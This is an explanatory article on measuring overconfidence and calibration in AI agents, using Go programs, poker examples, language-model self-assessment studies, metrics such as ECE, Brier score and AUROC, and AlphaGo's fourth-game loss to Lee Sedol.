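# Overconfidence in AI systems under uncertainty, and how it shows in game-playing agents

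## Confidence, risk-taking and what would count as overconfidence

An AI system is overconfident when its estimated chances of success are higher, on average, than its actual success rate. These estimates may be explicit, as when a language model estimates that it has an 80% chance of finishing a programming task, or implicit in the system's actions, as when it bets chips on a hand of cards. They should be judged by their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when a well-calibrated system gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

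Games are useful for studying overconfidence because an agent's estimates, its moves and the outcome can all be recorded, and the winner is clear. Much of the evidence comes from Go, where both players see the whole board and nothing is random, and from poker, where players hide their cards and luck decides individual hands. In both games, it is hard to distinguish an agent that misjudges its chances from one that judges them correctly and gambles anyway.

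### Go and the programs that play it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, trying to capture the opponent's stones or surround empty space (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). Stones never move once placed. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a group with no empty point next to it is captured and removed. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, since the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then counts the points they occupy and the empty points they surround, which are their territory. White typically gets 7.5 extra points for moving second, with the half point preventing a tie, and the higher total wins.

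Modern Go programs largely follow the design of AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). A *policy* is a neural network that gives each legal move a probability, so the program spends its time on promising moves. A *value estimate* is a number for how good a position is, which in Go is usually the probability of winning from it. *Tree search* looks ahead through possible moves and replies, evaluates the positions it reaches, and averages those evaluations back to the move that led there. In *self-play*, the program trains on games against copies of itself and uses each game's result to learn about the positions in it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes training the open-source program KataGo in this way, starting from random moves and using no human games. The main run took 19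 days and about 4.2 million games.

### What a winning probability means in a game without chance

In a game with dice or hidden cards, a probability of winning obviously refers to the unknown rolls or cards, but Go has neither. Every game of this kind has what Silver and colleagues call an optimal value function, which gives the result of each position under perfect play by both sides. Because the half point in Go's scoring rules out draws, the true value of a position is either a win or a loss, 100% or 0%. Nobody can compute this value for a full board in general, since about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game give roughly 250<sup>150</sup>, or 10<sup>360</sup>, possible sequences. A program therefore has to estimate it.

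AlphaGo's value network learned to predict the average result of games that continue from a position with the program's own policy choosing the moves for both sides, which can differ from the result of perfect play. Silver and colleagues scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so an average of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). The other 30% arises partly because play can continue in several ways, some of which lose, and partly because the network may give the same number to many similar positions, some of which are really won and others really lost.

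*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents built from large language models (LLMs), uses a related distinction from statistics. It separates epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which generally remains however much data there is. The rules of Go add no aleatoric uncertainty, so any in the game comes from the players.

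A winning probability refers to a particular population of players, even if unstated. A figure of 70% may be accurate for games between copies of a program but badly wrong against an opponent whose style never came up in self-play. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in.

A mistake is not by itself evidence of overconfidence. KataGo is far stronger than any human player, but *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that it had a 90.8% success rate in matches against an exact solver, a program that works out the true result of a position. That rate alone does not show whether KataGo was overconfident, because overconfidence also depends on the chances a program gave itself. A program with the same success rate would be well calibrated if it had put its chances at 91%, but overconfident if it had put them at 99%.

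### Four sources of a risky move

A move that looks reckless, in poker for example, may come from a wrong probability estimate, a taste for risk, an objective that rewards only winning, or a correct calculation that onlookers misjudge.

Suppose that a player must pay 30 chips to stay in a hand (to *call*) and that the pot already holds 70. Folding, or giving up the hand, costs nothing further, and no more betting will follow. If *p* is the chance of winning the hand, calling is worth on average

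70*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 30 chips.

This is zero at *p* = 0.30, so a player who wants chips should call above 30% and fold below it.

Suppose the true chance of winning is 25%. An agent that estimates 40% calls because it expects to gain 10 chips, but it loses 5 on average. Calling was the right decision given its estimate, but the estimate was too high, so the fault is overconfidence. A second agent correctly estimates 25% and calls anyway. It also loses 5 chips on average, but better information would not help it. This agent is *risk-seeking*, meaning that it judges the odds correctly but prefers a gamble to a surer option of equal or higher expected value.

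The two calls look identical to an observer, so an experimenter has to establish the agent's probability estimate separately. One way is to tell the agent the odds. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment, which they varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The sure payment at which a model switches is its *certainty equivalent*. A risk-neutral agent switches at about 10, the average value of the gamble, while a risk-averse agent switches at a lower amount and a risk-seeking one at a higher amount. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.6's figure counts as neutral because the offers were in whole tokens, so an agent that takes the sure payment from 10 upwards switches somewhere between 9 and 10.

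Most of the 2026 models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to neutral in this way, and the main exception, Claude Opus 5, leaned towards caution. If such models make rash bets when nobody states the odds, a general preference for risk is not the first explanation to consider. However, the gambles all had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent with a task to finish.

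The other way is to ask the agent for its own probability and then watch what it does. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. This is the same kind of bet as the poker call, but with a break-even point of 50% instead of 30%. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, but those chances were too high, so the decisions were poor. Several models were also somewhat risk-averse, so an agent can be both overconfident and cautious, and its caution can partly conceal its overconfidence.

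Rewarding an agent only for winning produces risky play even when its probabilities are correct. AlphaGo's training gave no credit for the size of a win, and Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes the program as optimising its chance of winning rather than its margin of victory. Suppose a Go player is behind and has two moves. One certainly loses by 5 points. The other wins 3% of the time and otherwise loses by 60. The second move is much worse in expected points, but it gives the only chance of winning, so an agent with correct probabilities and no preference for risk will choose it if only wins are rewarded. Wu remarks that strong players do something similar in many strategy games, preferring simple options when they are winning and seeking complication when they are losing. Whether a choice is risk-seeking therefore depends on what the agent is rewarded for, and a spectator who judges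 moves by points will misread a program that maximises its chance of winning.

Finally, spectators are sometimes wrong about a move. Go players have long regarded stones on the second line from the edge as a way to lose, because they gain little territory and leave the opponent strong towards the centre. In one game that DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* presents, the program played six of them for only 4 points of territory at the side. The stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo then wore down White's position and secured a winning advantage. DeepMind chose its own examples, and one good result does not prove a move correct, but the game is a good reason not to treat human surprise as a test of overconfidence. The same caution applies to poker. If the true chance of winning the hand above were 35%, calling would earn 5 chips on average but lose the hand 65% of the time, so anyone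 who judged the player by a single evening could easily mistake the call for recklessness.

### What "systematic" requires

An error is systematic when it goes in the same direction across many cases. A single defeat cannot show this, however confident the loser was, because a program that estimates its chance of winning at 90% should lose one such game in ten. AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in the fourth game of their 2016 match is only one case. The sample must also include wins, because after a loss every estimate above zero turns out to have been too high.

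Judging calibration also takes enough separate cases. Suppose a program gives itself a 70% chance of winning each of 100 separate games. If it is well calibrated, it will win 70 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so winning only 60 would be hard to attribute to luck. Winning 6 out of 10 with the same forecast could easily be luck. Positions from the same game of Go are not separate cases, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share one result. A program that is too optimistic for 100 moves of one lost game should therefore count as wrong about once. When Silver and colleagues trained a network for AlphaGo on complete games, it memorised their outcomes, so they switched to 30 million positions, each from a different game.

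In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so a program that overestimates Black's chance of winning by ten percentage points underestimates White's by the same amount. These errors cancel when averaged over both sides. A claim that a Go program is overconfident therefore has to specify whose chances it overestimates, such as those of the side it is playing or the side it rates as more likely to win.

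*Blind Spots* (2026), by contrast, found a consistent bias when it compared the success language models predicted for themselves with their actual success on two sets of computer tasks. Every model overestimated on both sets, by between 13 and 41 percentage points. If the errors had been only noise, some would have been underestimates.

Even an average over many cases can be misleading if the cases differ too much. An agent that is slightly underconfident in familiar situations and very overconfident in rare ones may have an average error near zero. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in the records of language-model agents working through long tasks, where pooling all the stages could hide overconfidence that appeared only late.

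### Three claims to test

The question whether AI agents are systematically overconfident thus divides into three claims, each of which could be false while another is true.

*Estimates run too high.* Over many independent cases, including wins, the average chance of success that an agent gives itself is higher than its actual success rate. Evidence that the errors cancel out, or that the estimates are consistently too low, would count against the claim of overconfidence. Underconfidence also hurts an agent's results. In the poker hand, an agent that estimates a true 35% chance of winning as 20% folds and gives up an average of 5 chips, the same amount the overconfident caller lost.

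One claim is that an agent's estimates exceed the truth by the most where the agent knows least. Self-play gives a reason to expect this, because 4.2 million games cover a tiny fraction of possible Go positions, and the network also produces estimates for the rest. The claim is hard to test because it requires measuring what the agent knows separately from how well it performs. In *Blind Spots*, the models' overconfidence was 2 to 3 points larger on the harder set of tasks. This fits the claim, but difficulty is an imperfect measure of what an agent doesn't know, since a hard task can be thoroughly familiar.

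*The error changes what the agent does.* This does not follow from the other two. A program that overrates each of its available moves by ten points still ranks them correctly and plays the same move. A poker agent that believes 60% when the truth is 45% is as overconfident as the one that believed 40% when the truth was 25%, but it is right to call because 45% is still above the 30% needed. An error does damage when it is larger for some options than for others, or when it moves the estimate past a threshold that changes the decision, such as that 30%. One can test for this by replacing the agent's probability with the corrected one, keeping its preferences the same, and checking whether its choice changes.

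## How to measure whether an agent's confidence is justified

Measuring overconfidence requires a list of cases, each pairing the agent's estimated chance of success, *p*, from 0 to 1, with the outcome, *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Several standard metrics summarise these cases, and they can give different results for the same agent, because some depend on the average level of the estimates and others on whether the estimates rise and fall with the agent's real chances. To see how they differ, suppose an agent plays 100 separate games, estimates an 80% chance of winning before each one, and wins 60.

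### The overconfidence gap and calibration error

The *overconfidence gap* is the mean estimate minus the success rate:

gap = mean of *p* − mean of *y*

Over 100 games, the gap between this agent's predicted and actual win rates is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the result, since 60 wins is five standard deviations below the expected 80.

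An agent can be poorly calibrated even when the gap between its mean estimate and its success rate is zero. Suppose an agent estimates a 90% chance of winning in each of 50 games and wins 35 of them, then estimates 30% in each of another 50 and wins 25. Its mean estimate and success rate are both 60%, but its estimates are 20 points too high in the first 50 games and 20 points too low in the rest. In a two-player game without draws, this agent overrates whichever side it thinks is ahead. For the side it favours in each game, its mean estimate is 80% and the success rate is 60%, so the gap is 0.20 again.

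A *reliability diagram* shows such errors. The experimenter sorts the estimates into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots each bin's success rate against its mean estimate. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence. The agent that always estimates 80% has a single point, 20 percentage points below the diagonal. The mixed agent has one point below the diagonal and one above it.

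*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> |*p*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>|

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of cases in bin *k*, *p*<sub>k</sub> is the mean estimate in that bin, and *q*<sub>k</sub> is its success rate. *ESTA* (2022) introduces a dataset of esports matches and uses ten equal bins. Its five models for predicting the winner have calibration errors between 0.034 and 0.047 on one map. The agent that always estimates 80% and the mixed agent both have an ECE of 0.20, because the absolute value removes the direction of the error. Readers therefore also need the gap or a diagram to tell whether an ECE reflects overconfidence.

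ECE also depends on how the experimenter draws the bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best. Bins with few games inflate ECE. If a bin holds only 10 games and the agent's estimate of 70% is exactly right, the observed success rate will still differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. Since absolute errors cannot cancel, a calibrated agent with few games per bin will appear substantially miscalibrated.

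### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = mean of (*p* − *y*)²

When the 80% agent wins, its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, and when it loses, the error is 0.8² = 0.64. Its score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. A forecaster that always estimates 60% for the same games scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

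The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, that forecasters worsen their expected score if they report anything other than their best estimate. ECE is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who knows the overall success rate can get an ECE of zero by giving that rate as every forecast.

The Brier score splits into parts that separate calibration from discrimination. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split for estimates that take a limited number of values. Within a bin where the estimate is *p* and the success rate is *q*, the average score is

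*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the agent's calibration error in that bin, squared. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is what remains when some games in the bin end in wins and others in losses. It is zero when the bin holds only wins or only losses. Averaging over all bins and rearranging the second term, with *ȳ* for the overall success rate, gives

Brier = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub>(*p*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>)² − Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub>(*q*<sub>k</sub> − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

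or reliability − resolution + uncertainty. *Reliability*, despite its name, is a penalty, and it is zero for a calibrated agent. *Resolution* grows as the success rates in the bins spread out from the overall rate, so it is high when the estimates separate likely wins from likely losses. *Uncertainty* depends only on the results. The formula is exact when every estimate in a bin is the same. For estimates that vary continuously, statisticians agree on what the terms should mean but still dispute their exact form, according to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020).

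For the 80% agent the sum is 0.04 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.28, and for the constant 60% forecast it is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. It gives every game the same probability, so nobody could use it to decide which games to play. Another forecaster might estimate 80% for 50 of the games, of which the agent wins 40, and 40% for the other 50, of which it wins 20. This forecaster is also calibrated, but its resolution of 0.04 lowers its score to 0.20.

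The uncertainty term equals the score from always stating the overall success rate, so it is a natural benchmark. By the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, a forecast is useful only if it scores lower than this, meaning that its resolution exceeds its reliability penalty. An overconfident forecast can still meet this standard. For example, if the 80/40 forecaster added 15 points to every estimate, it would be overconfident throughout but would score 0.22, better than the calibrated forecast that always states the overall success rate.

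A low Brier score is weak evidence against overconfidence, especially for strong agents. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games. If it always estimates its chance of winning at 95%, it scores 0.0475, and if it always estimates 100%, it scores 0.05. The scores are this close because the agent rarely loses.

### AUROC

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUROC*. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

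AUROC = P(*p*<sub>success</sub> > *p*<sub>failure</sub>) + ½ P(*p*<sub>success</sub> = *p*<sub>failure</sub>)

An AUROC of 1 means every success has a higher estimate than every failure, 0.5 means no discrimination, and a value below 0.5 means the agent tends to be more confident when it will fail. Any constant forecast scores 0.5. For the 80/40 forecaster, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a win with a loss. The win has the higher estimate in 1,200 pairs and the estimates are equal in 1,000, so counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71. The AUROC cannot detect overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the estimates, which stays the same if 15 points are added to each one.

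The following table gives the results for all five forecasters, each with 60 wins in 100 games.

| Estimates and wins | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in 100 games, 60 won | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 60% in 100 games, 60 won | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% in 50, 40 won; 40% in 50, 20 won | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% in 50, 40 won; 55% in 50, 20 won | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
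| 90% in 50, 35 won; 30% in 50, 25 won | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

### Judging a forecaster by its defeats

People usually examine a game program's confidence after it loses, so the wins that a fair sample needs are easy to leave out. Suppose a calibrated program estimates a 70% chance of winning before each of 100 games. It will still lose about 30 of them, and its estimate will be 0.70 too high in each loss and 0.30 too low in each win. Over 30 losses and 70 wins, these errors cancel (30 × 0.70 = 70 × 0.30 = 21), but a sample of only the losses would make the program look overconfident.

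Evaluating only cases selected by their outcome can make a good forecaster look worse than a bad one, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a forecaster with the best possible information and an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. In the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, shows the same effect in supermarket sales, where the forecast for every item that sold nothing on a given day looks too high. The remedy in both papers is to group cases by forecast and then look at the outcomes, as a reliability diagram does.

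Commentators often quote the highest winning chance that the loser ever had, which selects twice, once for the loss and once for the best moment in it. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, worked out how high that peak should be when the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose one side starts with a chance *s* of winning, and its estimate moves smoothly during play. Every game it wins must pass through 90% on the way to 100%, and it wins 90% of the games in which it gets that far. It must therefore reach 90% in *s*/0.9 of all games, and it loses a tenth of those, or *s*/9. By the same argument the other side reaches 90% and loses in (1 − *s*)/9 of games. Together these make 1/9, so the eventual loser was at 90% or more in about 11% of games. For a level *x* at or above the favourite's starting chance, the general formula is

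P(loser's peak ≥ *x*) = 1/*x* − 1

which gives about 5% of games for a peak of 95% and 1% for a peak of 99%. These are upper limits for estimates that move in jumps, as a Go program's do when somebody blunders.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner then compared the formula with the live winning chances published by the broadcaster ESPN. They detected no excess of blown leads in 1,848 American football games. In 8,276 basketball games, 6.3% fell in the range that should contain at most 5%. Even a sample of thousands of games may reveal only a small excess.

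### Shared results, assumed opponents and chosen moves

Counting positions from one game as separate cases makes any of these metrics look more precise than it is. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) estimates that in cricket, where an innings has about 120 balls, treating each ball as a separate case understates the uncertainty in a metric by a factor of roughly √120, or 11. The standard remedy is a *bootstrap* over whole games. The experimenter draws games at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the metric. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval.

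Evaluators do not have to discard positions from the same game. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) invented a simplified football game in which they could compute every true winning chance, and trained models on simulated matches of 56 plays. Models trained on all the plays were more accurate than those trained on one play per match. However, because plays from the same match share a result, the effective amount of data was halved, and ordinary bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Extra positions add no new results, but they help to show where in a game an error arises.

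A program's estimated chance of winning can differ from its actual win rate simply because its opponent differs from the one the estimate assumes. The published winning chances of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, come from a model of its games against itself at one time limit. Suppose a program estimates a 50% chance of winning at the start of every game, which is right against its equals. It might win 90% of its games against weak players and appear 40 points underconfident, then win 20% against a stronger program and appear 30 points overconfident, without misjudging a position in either match. An experimenter can separate the effect of the opponent's strength from errors about positions by comparing the gaps between estimated and actual win rates in different kinds of position against the same opponent.

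Draws cause a similar confusion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that estimates the expected result of a game, with a draw halfway between a win and a loss. For Stockfish, an evaluation of zero means a draw is nearly certain, so the expected score is half a point. Comparing that score with the share of games won would show a large gap even though there is no error. Counting a draw as *y* = 0.5 removes the problem.

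An agent usually plays the move with the highest of several noisy estimates, so its estimate for that move tends to be too high even when its estimates for all the moves are right on average. A record of only the chosen moves is not enough to distinguish this bias from a general tendency to overrate positions.

### Confidence over many steps

A game is a long series of dependent decisions, and so are most tasks for language-model agents. Lin and colleagues sorted 120 papers on uncertainty in such agents by the source of the uncertainty, how a method estimates or uses it, and the stage of the agent's work at which it applies. Besides epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, they list unreliable tools and environments, errors that accumulate from step to step, and agreement between agents that make the same mistakes as three sources specific to agents.

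An agent can be calibrated at each step of a task without being calibrated for the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with a task of two steps, both of which must succeed, and a single coin toss that decides both. An agent that estimates 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated on the steps, and multiplying its estimates gives 25% for the task. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The step estimates are the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to ask the agent for its chance of finishing the whole task and compare that with the final result.

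A proposed metric, *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE), measures calibration at chosen points along each run. It pairs each estimate of final success with the run's outcome, then calculates an ordinary ECE over all the pairs. In one experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-32B took at most six steps to answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several documents. Its TC-ECE was 0.125.

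That figure hid two opposite errors. At the first step, the model's estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low, and by the sixth they were 32 points too high. The reported gaps and success rates imply that the average estimate hardly moved, from about 49% to about 45%, while the success rate of the runs still going fell from 66% to 13%. Runs on easy questions had finished by then, and the model did not lower its estimates enough for the hard questions that remained. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, so the figures for that step are rough, but the shift towards overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of model and task that Lin and colleagues tested. Applying one correction to the estimates at all steps cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap between estimates and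 success rates for each stage, along with the number of cases.

Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' estimates with a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores with up to 50 steps, the step-count forecast had an AUROC of 0.755 for runs of Qwen3.5-9B, while the model's own estimates had an AUROC of 0.533. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.293, which means it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. After recalibration, its calibration error was below 0.001 but its AUROC was 0.498. Its estimates were then close to the constant 60% forecast above, which is calibrated but can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. These were small open models, and the one frontier model in the study attempted only the short HotpotQA task. Even so, the results show why calibration error should be reported with a measure of discrimination.

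### A test for a game-playing agent

A sound test starts by logging, at every decision, the agent's estimated value of the position and of each move it considers, both before and after any tree search, along with the move it plays. The experimenter also specifies in advance which opponent, time limit and scoring of draws the estimates refer to. The agent should not resign during the test, because if it gave up whenever its estimate fell below 5%, the experimenter couldn't learn how often it could have won from there. Lin and colleagues make the same point about agents that stop work when their confidence drops, and advise turning that rule off during evaluation.

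The opponents should include copies of the agent, against which its estimates ought to be most accurate, and programs whose games were not used to train the agent or to correct its estimates later. Some kinds of position should also be kept out of training and correction. *nflWAR* (2018) does something similar for American football. It tests its estimated chances of winning on seasons left out of the fitting and draws a separate reliability diagram for each quarter of play, and the estimates are reliable in all four. For Go, the experimenter can divide a game by move number. Dividing it by the fraction of the game completed would be a mistake, because the final length is unknown during play and can reveal the result. For example, 77% of the HotpotQA runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that lasted six.

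The definition of familiarity should not depend on how well the agent plays. An experimenter could count how often a tactical pattern occurs in the training games, and set the boundary between familiar and rare before seeing any results. Labeling positions unfamiliar after finding that the agent lost them would again group the cases by outcome. Each familiarity group must also be large enough, because when the true chance of winning is about 70%, a gap of five percentage points reaches two standard errors only after about 340 separate games.

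*iWinRNFL* (2017) explains a 70% winning chance as winning about 700 times if the game continued from the same state 1,000 times. Researchers can run this test on a board position, though not on a football game. If the players vary their moves, 1,000 continuations measure the agent's chance against that particular opponent with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. For endgames and small boards, an exact solver can supply the true result. In poker, the value of a hand depends on how the opponent plays hidden cards, so researchers often use an equilibrium strategy as a further reference.

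The last step is to measure what the errors cost. For each decision,

lost value = value of the best available move − value of the move played

with both values taken from replays and expressed in whatever the agent is rewarded for, such as games won or chips. Suppose a program estimates 75% for move A and 70% for move B, and plays A. If both estimates were 15 points too high, A was still the better move and the lost value is zero. But if replays give 55% for A and 65% for B, the estimates were only 12.5 points too high on average, yet the program has given up ten points of winning chance. Because replay results are noisy too, the experimenter should use one batch to identify the best move and a fresh batch to value it. Repeating the decisions with estimates corrected on other games then shows how much of the loss comes from overconfidence.

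## The game AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and lost only the fourth. In that game it made a serious mistake when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate fell sharply only eight moves later. Whether this is evidence of systematic overconfidence depends on how AlphaGo calculated the 70% and how often it made the same kind of error in other games.

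### How AlphaGo formed its estimates

AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves and evaluated positions with a value network and fast simulated games. Silver and colleagues trained two policy networks. The first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs in 160,000 games from an online Go server, and it picked the move the human had played in 57% of positions it had not seen before. The second began as a copy of the first and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. This self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one, yet AlphaGo as a whole was stronger when the human-trained network suggested the moves. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one.

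The value network was trained on games that the self-play network played against itself without tree search. Without search, the self-play network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan amateur program, but it was much weaker than the full AlphaGo. The value network therefore estimated the results of games between players well below the level of Lee Sedol or the AlphaGo that played him.

The fast simulated games, called *rollouts*, came from a much simpler policy. It took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but it matched the human's move only 24% of the time. Starting from the position in question, it played both sides to the end of the game, and AlphaGo recorded the winner. The overall evaluation of a position was a weighted average:

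*V* = (1 − *λ*)*v* + *λz*

Here *v* is the value network's output and *z* is the result of one rollout, both on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaGo was strongest with *λ* = 0.5, which gives the two equal weight. That version won at least 95% of its games against the other versions Silver and colleagues tried, including those that used only the value network or only rollouts.

The tree search decided which positions to evaluate. Each simulation started from the current position and moved down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest total of *Q* + *u* for the player whose turn it was. *Q* is the average evaluation from all earlier simulations that passed through the move, and *u* is a bonus for moves the search has not yet examined much:

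*u* = *c* × *P* × √*N*<sub>total</sub> / (1 + *N*)

*P* is the *prior*, the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search. *N* is the number of times the search has visited the move, *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of visits to all moves from the same position, and *c* is a constant. When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position there and updated the averages along the path. After the last simulation, it played the move with the most visits, which is less sensitive to outliers than playing the move with the highest average.

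### How a low prior hides a move

Because the bonus is proportional to the prior, the search can almost ignore a move that the policy network considers very unlikely. Suppose that *c* is 5, that the search has made 100,000 visits to a position, and that one move there has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits yet. Its bonus is

5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.16

The bonus starts at 0.16 on a scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to about 8 percentage points of winning chance, and a single visit halves it to 0.08. The search will try the move only if its estimated value is close to that of the best alternative.

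The low prior matters most when a move's strength becomes visible only later. Suppose it is the opponent's turn, and the opponent's best known reply has an average value of −0.40, or a 30% chance of winning. A surprising reply is in fact stronger, but its first evaluations come out at −0.60, or 20%, because the gain is several moves away. The search returns to it only when the bonus makes up the difference of 0.20. If the surprising reply has a prior of 0.1, it gets about 790 of the 100,000 visits, which may be enough to discover how good it is. If its prior is 0.0001, it has to wait for a second visit until the total passes 640,000, and after 10 million visits it will have had only about seven. (This ignores the best reply's own bonus, which is tiny after so many visits.)

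A few visits cannot check a long sequence of moves. If a reply works only when four precise moves follow it, and the search gives each of them 5% of the visits at its turn, about 6 in every million simulations that begin with the reply will reach the last move. AlphaGo has to neglect most legal moves. This saves a lot of computation and does little harm unless one of those moves is strong.

### Game 4

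AlphaGo played Black in the fourth game, on 13 March. Chris Garlock, managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*, reported that Lee was using a strategy he had been trying without success since game 2. Lee took secure territory near the edges, let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework elsewhere, and began invading it at move 40. By move 76, commentators had started to regard Lee's position as lost.

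At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between black stones in the centre of the board. The Chinese professional Gu Li called it a divine move. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's log of the match, described the move as brilliant and AlphaGo's reply at move 79 as a mistake. During the game, Hassabis posted that AlphaGo had not detected the mistake until around move 87. The value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

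Lee's wedge may not have worked against the best defence. Go players Solomon and Kirby agreed in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016) that Black had a stronger reply one point away from the one AlphaGo chose. According to an early post in the thread, two commentators, Kim Myungwan and Haylee, could not find a way to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. The stronger reply was hard to find, however, and the professional An Younggil acknowledged that he had not seen it while watching the game.

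If these players are right, AlphaGo's estimate before move 78 was not necessarily too high, because Black could still have kept the advantage. WFDD's radio report *After three losses master Go player scores win against computer* said AlphaGo lost because it misread Lee's move and so overestimated its odds of winning. That describes moves 79 to 86 well. Whether it also describes the moves before 78 depends on what the estimate means. A perfect player might have been winning, while AlphaGo, which was about to choose the wrong reply, had a much lower chance against Lee.

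AlphaGo played a series of bad moves from 87 to 101, which programs using this type of search often do once they are losing. Lee had taken the lead by move 92, and An Younggil identified AlphaGo's move 105 as the one that lost the game. AlphaGo found some good tactics between moves 131 and 141 but could not catch up. It resigned after 180 moves, when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%. The version that Silver and colleagues describe, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five months earlier, resigned at 10%. DeepMind had therefore changed at least some settings before the match in Seoul.

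### What the prior explains

The best-known explanation for the loss is that AlphaGo gave move 78 a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. This figure is second-hand, from a contributor to the forum thread who remembered it from an interview with Hassabis and was unsure whether it came from the policy network. If it did, it was the prior, and the arithmetic above shows why AlphaGo would hardly have examined the wedge when choosing move 77 or any earlier move.

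A low prior would also have left AlphaGo badly prepared once Lee played the move. AlphaGo continued searching while its opponent was thinking, but after each move it kept only the part of its search tree that followed from that move. Because it had searched little of what followed an unexpected move, it had to analyse the new position almost from scratch. AlphaGo spent about a minute on its reply to the wedge, roughly its usual time, according to a chart cited by another contributor to Solomon and Kirby's thread.

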